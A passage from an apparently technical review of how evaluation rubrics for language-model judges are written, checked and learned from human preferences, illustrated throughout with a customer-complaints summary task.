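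Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. One human-written idea was the same both times. Its two sets of ratings correlated only moderately (0.59, where 1 would be perfect consistency), and its average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10. The paper treats the rise as drift, but the rise was not statistically significant, and the weight researchers gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria didn't change detectably. Most of the change in ratings therefore looks like researchers applying a fairly stable standard inconsistently.

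Even so, inconsistent ratings can mislead a team. Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted a model's scoring to match the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas. People rated the new ideas 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the apparent improvement disappeared when the researchers subtracted the rise in the unchanged idea's rating. The complaints team could make the same mistake if it compared this month's grades with last month's. Repeating a few summaries in each batch would guard against this.

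*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that annotators learn as they label. Its 25 annotators looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again. On average they kept only 65% of their original labels for a technique, though the total number of labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816. Many of the changes followed a pattern. Annotators often replaced the vague category "Liking" with the more specific "Labeling", and they kept only 41% of their "Liking" labels, compared with about 75% for techniques with clear signs in the text.

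Language models that learned from the second set of labels were slightly better at predicting the majority labels for 800 texts from the two weeks in between. With 30 examples, one model's score rose from 0.521 to 0.536, where 1 is a perfect match. This is weaker support than it appears, because the test labels came from the same annotators after some practice, and the later labels might match them better simply because the annotators had settled into habits. But the psychologists and communication experts wrote more observations the second time, while the parents, teachers and teenagers did not. This difference is easier to explain if the experts were learning.

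A person can give different reasons for the same judgment at different times. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and named the function of each, then repeated the work months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different names. The duty manager might object to the same sentence twice, calling it "irrelevant" in March and "confusing" in May. The team should check which sentence the manager objected to before concluding that the manager's standard has changed.

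Suppose the manager regrades 40 summaries and changes six grades. If three go from good to bad and three from bad to good, with no common reason, the team should suspect inconsistency and try to word the criteria more clearly. If all six go from good to bad, chance is an unlikely explanation, because six changes that were each equally likely to go either way would all go the same way only once in 32 times. But a bad mood could also make the manager grade every summary more strictly. An expert in education told Chopra and colleagues that it is easy to be harsh on the first couple of essays when working from a rubric written in advance. So the team should check what the six summaries have in common. If they all leave out a threat to contact the regulator, and the manager fails them again a week later, the manager has found a new criterion.

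### Code or a judge?

A program can check some criteria, but others need a judge. Participants in the EvalGen study generally wanted code to check formats, counts, and required or forbidden words, and a judge for anything fuzzier. Several didn't trust their own grades on criteria such as a word limit, which people check poorly but a program can apply exactly.

| Criterion for a complaint summary | Check | Reason |
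|---|---|---|
| Has no more than 80 words | Code | A program can count exactly |
| Leaves out the customer's account number | Code | Account numbers have a fixed pattern |
| States what the customer is asking for now | Judge | The request can take any wording, and may have changed during the thread |
| Gives any deadline that staff have promised | Judge | Code can find a date but can't tell whether staff promised it |

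Code is easier to inspect than an LLM judge. One participant was happy to read a check of up to about ten lines but would evaluate a longer one by its results. Several found LLM judges harder to trust, partly because they are harder to edit. But code applies a rule literally, even when the rule doesn't capture what the person meant. Participants didn't want hashtags in the list of entities, so EvalGen wrote a program that looked for the "#" character. This suited a participant who was content for "#Nike" to become "Nike", but not another who didn't want the model to extract anything from a hashtag at all. Grading more outputs could not fix this because every candidate program implemented the same wrong interpretation, so that participant had to rewrite the criterion.

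### Measuring the checks

With graded outputs and a set of checks, a team can measure how well the two agree. An output fails the set if it fails any one check. Shankar and colleagues define coverage as the share of bad outputs that fail, and the false failure rate (FFR) as the share of good outputs that fail. They combine these into a score called alignment, the harmonic mean of coverage and 1 − FFR:

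$$\text{Alignment} = \frac{2 \times \text{Coverage} \times (1 - \text{FFR})}{\text{Coverage} + (1 - \text{FFR})}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a set of checks can't score well if either number is low. Alignment is 0 both when the checks fail every output, even though coverage is then perfect, and when they pass every output.

Suppose the duty manager has graded 40 summaries, 16 as bad and 24 as good. The team's checks catch 12 of the bad ones and wrongly fail 3 of the good ones. Coverage is 12/16, or 0.75, and the false failure rate is 3/24, or 0.125. Alignment is then 2 × 0.75 × 0.875 / (0.75 + 0.875), or about 0.81.

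Adding a check can raise both coverage and the false failure rate, but it can never lower either. If a new check caught two of the four remaining bad summaries and failed five more good ones, coverage would rise to 0.875, but the false failure rate would reach 0.33 and alignment would fall to 0.76. The team might still want the new check, because alignment gives the two rates equal weight, and at a complaints desk a missed deadline may be far worse than a second look at a good summary. One EvalGen participant asked for a separate limit on false failures for each criterion, because some criteria "must absolutely pass" and others needn't.

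The individual errors are worth reading too. Each of the three good summaries that failed points to a faulty check or a grade the manager would now change. The four bad summaries that passed may have a fault that no criterion covers yet.

These figures are rough. With only 16 bad summaries, each one changes coverage by about six percentage points. The figures also make the criteria look better than they are, because the team wrote the criteria from these same summaries. A fair test needs held-out labels, which are grades the team reserves for testing.

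The choice of outputs to grade also affects the result. Once some checks exist, EvalGen uses them to guess which ungraded outputs are bad, giving more weight to failures on checks that most outputs pass. It then alternates between likely bad and likely good outputs when selecting what to grade next. In a test with 16 graded outputs, alignment varied widely across ten trials of random selection, while methods based on these guesses did consistently better.

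Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that writes its own criteria and checks with no human input. One task was to write product descriptions from Amazon listings and reviews. Two of the researchers graded all 100 descriptions and found 49 bad, often because they repeated criticism from the reviews or ran too long. EvalGen used four criteria chosen by a person and 16 of the grades, and its four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions. SPADE used all 100 grades and nine checks, but caught 49%. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. Alignment, which combines these two measures, was 0.66 for EvalGen and 0.54 for SPADE.

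To find negative comments, SPADE wrote a program that searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", while EvalGen used a judge to decide whether the description was positive throughout. On a second task, extracting facts but no personal details from 84 medical conversations, EvalGen needed three checks and SPADE needed five, but both had 33% coverage and a 10% false failure rate.

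The result on product descriptions favours having a person choose the criteria, though it comes from one dataset, and the people who chose them were researchers who knew what they were testing. EvalGen's checks are also not accurate enough to use unsupervised. They rejected about 56 of the 100 descriptions, and about 20 of those were good.

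## Asking a model to write the criteria

A language model can draft a rubric before anyone has graded an output, and the draft costs almost nothing. EvalGen's users started from criteria that GPT-4 suggested, and the complaints team could quickly get a similar list. It would look sensible but would probably leave out some of what the duty manager cares about and include things the manager doesn't need.

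### Drafting from the task alone

The simplest method is to give the model only a description of the task. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that asks the model to first identify what the user wants and under what constraints. The model then sketches a good answer, lists the ways an answer is likely to fail, and turns these notes into four to seven questions that a judge can check.

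The complaints team might give the model this request: "Summarise this thread for a duty manager who has a minute to choose between a refund, an engineer, a phone call and leaving it until tomorrow." Parsing the request gives a reader, a time limit and four possible decisions. The sketch might be "She wants a refund for a double charge, and staff promised an answer by Friday." One likely failure is reporting a request the customer has since dropped, which leads to the question "Does the summary state what the customer is asking for now?"

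Other prompts add rules about form. The prompt in *From Structure to Validity* (2026) requires questions that don't overlap and that a judge can answer independently. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, want each criterion to test one thing, have an explicit pass condition and make sense without any other criterion. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) ties every item to a word-for-word quotation from the task. That would stop a model from requiring, say, an unrequested apology to the customer, but it would also exclude requirements that the task leaves unstated. The request above doesn't mention a regulator, so no quotation could support a criterion about threats to contact one.

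A well-formed rubric can still let bad outputs through. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), this can happen when the model omits an essential criterion or words one too loosely. For example, "Describes the customer's problem" is too loose because a summary would pass if it correctly reported the double charge but wrongly said the customer wants no refund.

### Splitting criteria and adding roles

A rubric drafted from the task alone can be worse than no rubric. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, where one answer is correct and the other is subtly wrong. GPT-4o chose correctly in 55.6% of pairs without a rubric and in 42.9% with a rubric it had written from the task alone, below the 50% expected from guessing. When they showed it eight sample answers before it wrote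 the rubric, its accuracy was 66.8%.

Shen and colleagues then refine the rubric by recursive decomposition and filtering:

1. The model proposes criteria from the task and the eight sample answers.
2. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
3. The method drops any criterion that favours a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and any that largely repeats another.
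4. These two steps repeat until the method has rejected 15 proposals.
5. The final weights keep criteria that tend to give the same verdicts from dominating the score.

For example, if seven of eight complaint summaries pass "Covers the key facts", the model would split it into criteria such as "States what the customer is asking for now" and "Gives any deadline that staff have promised", which fewer summaries are likely to meet.

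Shen and colleagues justify these steps with a bound on the chance that a rubric picks the wrong answer. Suppose each criterion *j* votes for one answer or the other (+1 or −1). Let *μ*ⱼ be its average vote in favour of the better answer, *w*ⱼ its weight, and *V* the variance of the criteria's errors after weighting and adding them up. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{\left(\sum_j w_j \mu_j\right)^2}{2V}\right)$$

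The bound gets tighter as the fraction grows. Criteria that tend to favour better answers increase the numerator, but criteria with correlated errors also increase *V*. If a rubric grows from 5 to 20 equally good, equally weighted criteria with independent errors, the fraction quadruples. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the fraction grows by only about 14%, so adding many near-duplicate criteria helps little.

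The full method raised the average number of criteria per rubric from 7.4 to about 20, and GPT-4o's accuracy to 73.3%. Much of this improvement depended on good sample answers. When a small Llama model supplied some of the samples in place of Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy was 60.3%. The filter also relies on the stronger model writing better answers. At the complaints desk, a stronger model might write longer summaries, and the filter could remove the 80-word limit that the manager needs.

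Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, vary the point of view instead. They prompt a model five times, giving it a different role each time (user, expert in the field, educator, AI researcher and linguist). In each role, the model reads one sample answer and writes three to seven yes/no criteria with weights from 1 to 3. In one example, the request was to analyze the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. The single-role rubric gave the most weight to listing all the companies, while the five-role rubric rewarded saying that this was impractical and setting a narrower scope.

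The extra roles improve judging more than extra criteria alone do. When a small Qwen model both wrote the criteria and judged with them, the five roles reached 55.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 45.1% for five drafts from a single role. Fu and colleagues report this comparison only for that small model, but the five roles also beat one single-role draft on all five models they tried.

They remove only exact duplicates, reasoning that agreement between roles can show that a criterion is important. This conflicts with Shen and colleagues' warning about overlap. The NASDAQ rubric has two top-weighted criteria about admitting that the request is infeasible, so an answer gains or loses twice for the same thing. A complaints team could use roles closer to its own work, such as a duty manager, an engineer and an investigator, but somebody would have to remove the investigator's criteria that make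 the summary too long for the manager.

### How much a human rubric adds

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a judge's error comes from its rubric. They collected pairs of answers with a recorded human preference from existing datasets and kept 1,147 that were difficult in at least one of three ways. Some pairs answered instructions with several requirements, including unstated ones, such as avoiding jargon when explaining blockchain to grandparents. In others, the answer people had rejected looked better because it was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident. On a third group, model judges had made at least two kinds of reasoning error.

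Experts then wrote two to ten yes/no criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers. Two of them worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Each judge compared the answers in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the instruction, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge agreed with the human preference.

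| Judge | No rubric | Self-written rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Gemini-3-Pro gained 3.1 points from its own rubric and another 22.1 from the human one. On a sample of 100 pairs, two human annotators reached 92% with the human rubrics but 61% with Gemini's, so better judges alone would not have closed the gap.

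One instruction asked for Java code to convert SQL queries into MongoDB queries "to handle all the cases". The human-written rubric required the answer to say that this was unrealistic, define the cases it would cover and provide code for those. The model-written rubric required a specific library that the user hadn't mentioned and required the code to cover literally every case. It therefore favoured an answer that falsely claimed to be complete over one that stated its limits. Another instruction asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The model-written rubric rewarded an answer that assumed 3% and penalised one that asked for the rate.

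### Why the scores are so low

Without a rubric, DeepSeek-v3.2 did worse than guessing, which would score 50%. This is possible because the selection favoured pairs in which the worse answer looks better. A judge that scores poorly on these pairs can do far better on ordinary ones. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 55.2% on RubricBench without a rubric but averaged 87.0% across three standard benchmarks. The selection may also exaggerate the advantage of human rubrics, since some pairs were included because model judges had reasoned badly about them, but no pairs were included because a human rubric had failed.

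Self-written rubrics are also weak outside trick questions. On the three standard benchmarks, GPT-OSS-120B's average fell from 87.0% to 78.5% when it used its own rubrics.

Newer models had not closed the gap on RubricBench by mid-2026. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% without a rubric and 60.3% with one it wrote itself. Five other judges averaged 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with self-written ones, so the small gains in Zhang and colleagues' table are not dependable. Criteria derived from existing preference pairs reached 82.8%.

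In October, Tkachenko and colleagues reported 59.8% for Rubricon, counting only pairs whose scores differed clearly. Rubricon uses GPT-5.1 to draft five rubrics, keeps the one that best separates strong answers from weak ones, and then adds and removes criteria. Recursive decomposition reached 58.7% in the same test, so its large gain on JudgeBench did not carry over.

Newer models that are stronger than GPT-5.4 may write better rubrics. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) tested some of them, including Opus-5, on medical questions. The researchers edited answers to pass or fail one rubric and checked whether the score on another rubric also changed. The effect differed depending on whether the edits targeted the generated or the expert rubric, which suggests that the two are still not interchangeable.

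### When the rubric is right and the judge is wrong

Even with human rubrics, the best judges were wrong on about 15% of the pairs. Some of those pairs are probably matters of taste, but Zhang and colleagues also identified four ways in which judges misapplied a correct rubric:

- **Treating a requirement as optional.** A rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer supplied only a patch, then chose it for its better explanation.
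- **Changing the weights.** A user wanted a screenplay about a real quarterback from the NFL, the American football league. Neither answer had one, so the judge counted how many criteria each answer met, as if all of them mattered equally.
- **Inventing a tie-breaker.** Two answers about drinking water met every criterion. The judge chose between them on a health point that wasn't in the rubric.
- **Refusing to reject.** Neither of two answers to the SQL request did the conversion properly. The judge chose one because its code would compile, although the conversion itself was only described in comments.

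A team can prevent some of these errors by taking the final decision away from the judge. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, the model judges each item separately and a fixed calculation combines the verdicts. The complaints team could write a program that fails any summary that omits the customer's request, however well the rest reads. The team would still need a rule for ties and an option to reject both summaries.

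### Thinking of criteria and picking them

Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria directly, using a language model to match the rubrics from five generation methods against the human ones. The best method recovered 53.8% of the human criteria, though it was helped by prompts that started from broad categories people had chosen. It averaged 14.6 criteria per instruction, of which 68.7% matched nothing in the human rubric. They call these unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh, since an expert's short list can leave out a sensible criterion.

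Generating more rubrics didn't help either. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57%. With only two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4%. These results suggest that models fail to generate the criteria that matter.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in November. They used legal tasks such as writing a memo on a supplier from a folder of contracts and emails. Senior practitioners had written between 58 and 73 criteria for each of the four tasks held back for testing, some as precise as stating a contract's total value of $43.2 million. To generate its own criteria, GPT-5.6 searched the documents freely, by contract provision, by following a company or person from one document to another, and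 by checking stated facts. It also went back over its criteria to add missing figures and names. The resulting 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task included 87.6% of those the practitioners had written.

An automatic ranking then chose 60 candidates without seeing the experts' list, and these covered only 34.9% of it. A selection of 60 that used the experts' list as an answer key covered the full 87.6%, so the limit of 60 didn't cause the low coverage.

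The ranking was crude, though. It converted each candidate *c* into a list of numbers representing its meaning and averaged its similarity to its five nearest neighbours, *N*₅(*c*):

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{c' \in N_5(c)} \cos(c, c')$$

The formula scores a criterion highly if the pool contains several others like it, so the top 60 can be full of near-repeats, while an important criterion that appears once scores low. The 34.9% is therefore evidence of how badly this formula selects, not of how well a capable model would do if asked to choose a balanced set of 60. The limited evidence on that is discouraging. When Karkehabadi and colleagues had a model prune the pool, the result scored worse than the full pool on a measure combining coverage with the share of useful criteria.

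The 87.6% is also uncertain. GPT-5.6 wrote the candidates and decided which ones matched the experts' criteria, and no person checked its decisions. A model may too often judge its own wording equivalent to an expert's.

The two studies measured different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. If a method stops at 15 criteria, a missing criterion may be one the model would never generate or one it would have listed twentieth. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with 32 rubrics can't distinguish these cases because it measured the judge's accuracy, not how many human criteria the combined rubrics contained. They also matched criteria strictly, rejecting any that were much broader than the human one.

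The tasks also differed. Many legal criteria correspond to a fact in the documents, which a model will find if it searches thoroughly. But the words "handle all the cases" don't imply that a model should reward an answer for admitting it can't. Models can still think of such criteria when prompted differently, as the NASDAQ example shows. Karkehabadi and colleagues found the same pattern. Each new way of searching added 6 to 10 percentage points of coverage, while generating more in the existing ways added at most 1.5.

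The most likely explanation is that a model can list most of the relevant criteria if it approaches the task from several angles, but is poor at judging which ones matter to the reader. Nobody has tested this directly by measuring how many of RubricBench's human criteria appear in a large, varied pool of model-written ones. If the explanation is right, the complaints team should ask the model for a long list and let the manager choose from it.

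### Applying its own rubric

A model might at least use its own criteria consistently. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) tested this in *Learning to Judge* with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, each wrote rubrics for four whole tasks, which is closer to the complaints team's situation than a new rubric for every prompt. The tasks included the news summaries from *SummEval* and the chat replies from *USR*. Each model then scored outputs with its own rubric, once with a few scored examples in the prompt and once without.

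Siro and colleagues found that agreement between the two sets of scores ranged from 41% to 92%. It was below 70% for nine of the 20 combinations of model and task, although they describe agreement as typically 70–90%.

Consistency is also weak evidence that a score is right. GPT-4o was 92% consistent with its own rubric on summaries of biomedical papers, but when the models applied human-written rubrics to those summaries, their scores correlated with people's at −0.09 to 0.30. On chat replies, the correlation was about 0.8. The models also disagreed with one another on the biomedical summaries even when they shared a rubric, so a team that changes its judge may get different scores from the same criteria.

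Most of GPT-4o's criteria for news summaries matched the human criteria in *SummEval*, but those are broad qualities, such as coherence and relevance, that any model is likely to list. The result therefore may not contradict RubricBench, although it seems to. Models and people still scored the coherence of summaries differently, so a model can list the same criterion as people but apply a different standard.

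### Editing the draft

Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review a generated rubric. The developers of *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, found that model-written drafts needed significant changes by experts before they could grade accurately. For the complaints desk, the manager's changes might look like this:

| Question in the draft | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
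| Does the summary describe the customer's problem? | Replace with "States what the customer is asking for now, or says that the thread doesn't make it clear" | A summary can describe the problem and still get the request wrong |
| Does it list the main events in order? | Delete | The manager has a minute and doesn't need a timeline |
| Is it clear, concise and professional? | Replace with a limit of 80 words, checked by code | It tests three things at once, and nearly every summary would pass two of them |
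| Does it recommend what to do next? | Delete | The manager makes that decision |
| Does the thread support every statement? | Keep | It catches errors such as "no refund" |
| None | Add "Gives any deadline that staff have promised" | The manager needs it to plan the day |
| None | Add "Mentions any threat to contact the regulator" | The manager knows that this makes a complaint urgent, but the task description doesn't mention it |

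The second half of the first replacement deals with the fault in the SQL and savings examples. Some customers write ten angry messages without saying what they want. If the rubric required every summary to state a request, a summary that made one up could pass, and an accurate summary would fail.

The manager can delete any question they would never reject a summary over, since it only adds noise to the score. They should also mark the criteria that every summary must meet, so that good spelling can't make up for a missing deadline.

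A plausible draft is easy to accept, so the manager should write their own list before reading the model's, then check what each list is missing.

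## Recovering criteria from choices people have already made

Besides a rubric draft, the complaints team may already have preference pairs. Two summaries of the same thread form a pair if the duty manager graded one good and the other bad. Criteria induction uses these pairs to infer written criteria that would explain the manager's choices, without the manager having to give a reason for any of them.

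### Compressing choices into a few rules

Constitutional AI started from written principles and had a model use them to choose between answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, turned this around, starting from the choices and searching for the principles. Let *c* be a list of principles, *p*ₒ the recorded choices, and *p*ₘ(*c*) the choices that a judge *M* makes when its prompt contains the list. The task is then

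$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Agreement is the percentage of pairs in which the judge makes the recorded choice. Limiting the list to *n* principles forces it to generalise. Without the limit, the list could contain a separate rule for every pair, such as "prefer the summary that mentions the double charge on 3 March", and would be useless for the next thread.

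Nobody can search through every possible list of sentences, so the algorithm generates a large number of rules and discards most of them:

1. A language model reads one pair at a time, along with the recorded choice, and proposes several rules that could explain it. By default it does this with two different prompts, to get a wider range of rules.
2. An embedding model and a standard clustering method group rules with similar meanings.
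3. The algorithm picks one rule at random from each group, which removes most duplicates.
4. A model applies each remaining rule to every pair and answers "first", "second" or "not relevant". Comparing these answers with the recorded choices shows how often each rule is right and wrong.
5. The algorithm drops rules that don't help to reproduce the choices and, by default, rules that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by right answers minus wrong ones and keeps the top *n*.

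With 60 pairs from the complaints desk, the last two steps might look like this:

| Rule | Relevant pairs | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select the summary that says what the customer wants | 40 | 34 | 6 | 28 | Keep |
| Select the more detailed summary | 58 | 35 | 23 | 12 | Keep |
| Select the summary that mentions a threat to contact the regulator | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | Drop |

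The rule about the regulator is never wrong, but it applies to only 8% of the pairs, so the algorithm drops it. The threshold keeps out rules that explain one or two odd choices, but it also removes rare but important criteria. To keep those criteria, the team would have to lower the threshold or add them by hand.

Steps 4 and 5 contribute the most. When Findeis and colleagues left them out, performance fell on every dataset they tried. Removing duplicates had mixed effects, and in some tests the judge did better when the list contained duplicates. Findeis and colleagues suggest that repeating a rule may help when it goes against the model's own preferences.

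### Testing on reversed choices

Language models already share many ordinary human preferences, so it is hard to tell whether a list of rules, or constitution, has added anything. Findeis and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 648 pairs of answers from AlpacaEval, each compared by four people, and found that it agreed with the majority about as often without a constitution as with one.

They therefore reversed all the choices, so the worse answer counted as the preferred one. On 65 reversed pairs, GPT-4o with its default prompt agreed with only 27% of the choices. With a constitution derived from 65 other reversed pairs, it agreed with 66%. When they repeated the test with 324 pairs for deriving the constitution and 324 for testing it, agreement was 34% with the default prompt and 61% with the constitution.

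The rules clearly gave the judge criteria it would not have applied by default. But they lost much of the information in the choices, since reversing the default judge's verdicts would have scored about 73% in the smaller test and 66% in the larger one. The rules' usefulness also depends on the judge. Given the same constitutions that GPT-4o could follow, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than guessing.

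No complaints team wants reversed preferences, but its manager may well prefer something different from what a model usually writes, such as a blunt two-line summary instead of a polished paragraph. The manager's choices between a few dozen pairs of outputs could reveal this kind of preference.

They could also reveal preferences that the team would rather not keep. Findeis and colleagues tested a rule to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It matched about 57% of the choices it applied to on both PRISM and Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). A rule favouring numbered lists matched 73% on AlpacaEval but applied to only 12% of the pairs. Like the features that Movva and colleagues extracted, these rules describe which answers won, and the people who chose those answers might not defend the rules if they read them. Because the rules are readable, the team can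 delete any it doesn't want.

### Contrasting, checking and compressing

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) generates a rubric for each prompt instead of one list for a whole dataset. A model receives the prompt with the preferred and rejected answers, then writes hard rules, which cover the prompt's explicit requirements, and principles, which describe broader qualities that distinguish the better answer. The same model then judges the pair using the rubric, and *OpenRubrics* discards the rubric if the model chooses the rejected answer.

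They used the remaining rubrics to train two models with eight billion parameters each. One writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other judges with it. The pair averaged 70.1% on a set of benchmarks, 8.4 points above the best competing judge of similar size. The same base model without this training scored 57.7% when it wrote and applied its own rubrics.

In one example, the prompt asked for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two competing judges chose the longer, more detailed answer, which exceeded the limit. The trained judge applied the limit as a hard rule and chose correctly.

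Checking a rubric against the pair it came from is a weak test, because the model was told which answer was preferred before it wrote the rubric. "Prefer the summary that mentions Tuesday" would pass if only the preferred summary mentioned Tuesday. *CDRRM* (2026) has the model profile both answers first and write the rubric from the differences between the profiles, but then uses the same kind of check. The benchmark results are better evidence, because the trained model writes those rubrics without seeing any answers. Still, many of the choices in *OpenRubrics* came from models. For example, reward models ranked the answers to its science and medical questions, so some of the recovered criteria reflect those rankings rather than human choices.

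Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, use a method known as Auto-Rubric to produce one reusable rubric from very few pairs. If a proposed rubric fails to reproduce the choice it came from, the model revises it and tries again, up to ten times. The method then selects a varied subset of all the resulting rules by maximising their coding rate. An embedding model again converts each rule in a set *R* into numbers, which form one column of a matrix *E*. With a tolerance ε, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5, the coding rate is

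$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}\,E^\top E\right)$$

The coding rate is higher when the rules differ in meaning. If every column has length 1, a single rule has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an exact copy leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding a rule with an unrelated meaning raises it to 1.10. In a larger set, a near-copy can even lower the rate, so the method has a natural stopping point. It stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 rules, which a model then organised under five headings.

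With this rubric, the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference pairs. A reward model built on the same base model and trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%. Qwen3-8B already scored 74.4% with no rubric, so most of its ability to recognise good answers came from its earlier training. Xie and colleagues' claim that the rubric required about 370,000 times less data therefore overstates how much the 70 pairs contributed. The best trained reward model in their comparison averaged 90.9% over four benchmarks, against 84.6% for the rubric.

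The improvement over Inverse Constitutional AI depended on the judge. When Qwen3-8B was the judge, the older method averaged 84.5% over the same benchmarks, almost level with the newer one, but it was 2.7 points behind with the larger Qwen3-32B. Checking and revising each rubric raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 2.4 points over writing it once, and selecting rules by coding rate beat selecting them at random by 3.2 points.

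A successor, *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), applies the approach to generated and edited images. It proposes five rubrics per pair, checks and revises them, and has a model merge those that pass into a single structured rubric. Judges that used this rubric agreed with people 1.7 to 6.3 points more often than the same judges without it.

### Learning how much each rule counts

A list of rules doesn't tell a judge what to do when two of them conflict. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, learn a weight for each rule from 256 pairs of images. A model that can read images scores each image on each rule, using the probability it assigns to the answer "yes". For pair *i* and rule *j*, let Δ*s*ᵢⱼ be the first image's score minus the second's, and let *z*ᵢ be 1 if people preferred the first image and −1 if they preferred the second. The method chooses the weights *w*ⱼ that minimise

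$$\lambda \sum_j |w_j| \;-\; \sum_i \log \sigma\Big(z_i \sum_j w_j\, \Delta s_{ij}\Big)$$

This is a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. The second term is small when the weighted rules give higher scores to the images people preferred, and σ converts a score into a probability. The first term adds a penalty of λ for every unit of weight. If a rule improves the predictions too little to offset its penalty, its weight falls to exactly zero and it drops out of the rubric.

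Kao and colleagues then look for pairs that the weighted rules still get wrong. They ask a model what the rubric is missing, add the rules it suggests, and fit the weights again. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the final rubric reached 62.5% on a benchmark of generated images that did not supply the training pairs. The same model scored 59.4% when it compared each pair of images without the rubric.

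Adding the regression to rules from an earlier method, AutoRule, raised the score only from 59.1% to 59.2%. Allowing only positive weights raised it to 60.1% and also makes the rubric easier to read, because an image can never lose points for meeting a criterion. Most of the remaining gain came from learning from the misjudged pairs and from choosing a more varied set of pairs at the start. Learned rubrics helped a stronger judge, Gemini-3-Flash, less. It scored 70.8% by direct comparison and 70.8% or 71.4% with learned rubrics, depending on which dataset supplied the pairs.

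Sun and colleagues, whose rubrics did well on RubricBench, take the focus on difficult pairs further with a method that borrows from the support vector machine, a classifier that sets its boundary using the cases closest to it. They began with about 36,600 pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, and asked a model which criterion would distinguish the two answers in each pair. When they asked what makes a good response instead, accuracy on RubricBench fell by 9.3 points.

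The rules go into a shared bank. For a new prompt *x*, a small neural network gives each rule *i* a relevance αᵢ(*x*), and the rule also has a general weight *w*ᵢ. The judge compares the two answers on each selected rule, producing a number *z*ᵢ between −1.25 and 1.25. Most of this number depends on which answer passes, and the last 0.25 on which is better. The overall margin is

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i$$

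and the first answer wins if *F* is positive. Suppose the rule "states what the customer is asking for now" has a combined weight of 0.6, and "wastes no words" has 0.3. Summary A states the request and B doesn't, so *z* is 1.25 for the request. Both are short enough to pass the other rule, but B is tighter, so *z* is −0.25 there. *F* is 0.75 − 0.075, or 0.675, and A wins.

After each round of fitting, Sun and colleagues collect the pairs that the rules misjudge or only narrowly get right. A model writes a plausible but inferior alternative to the preferred answer, and the hardest of the available alternatives is paired with that answer for further training. The method adds rules based on these cases and prunes weak or redundant ones. After three rounds, the bank held about 1,000 rules, of which the judge used six for each prompt.

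With the six selected rules, GPT-OSS-120B came within 0.3 points of the 83.1% it scored on RubricBench with human-written rubrics. With rubrics it wrote itself, it was 24.1 points behind. Rules learned with this judge also worked for four other judges, which scored 77.4% to 82.4%. Human rubrics were still much better on safety questions, with a score of 92.5%, compared with 83.8% with the rules.

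Much of what the method learned is in the weights it gives the rules, so a complaints manager who read only the text of such a rubric would miss it. When Sun and colleagues kept the six selected rules but weighted them equally, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 64.3%.

### Ten choices, two explanations

Suppose the manager has compared ten pairs of summaries. In every pair, the manager preferred the longer summary, which was also the only one that named the customer's request. The rules "prefer the longer summary" and "prefer the summary that names the customer's request" each reproduce all ten choices.

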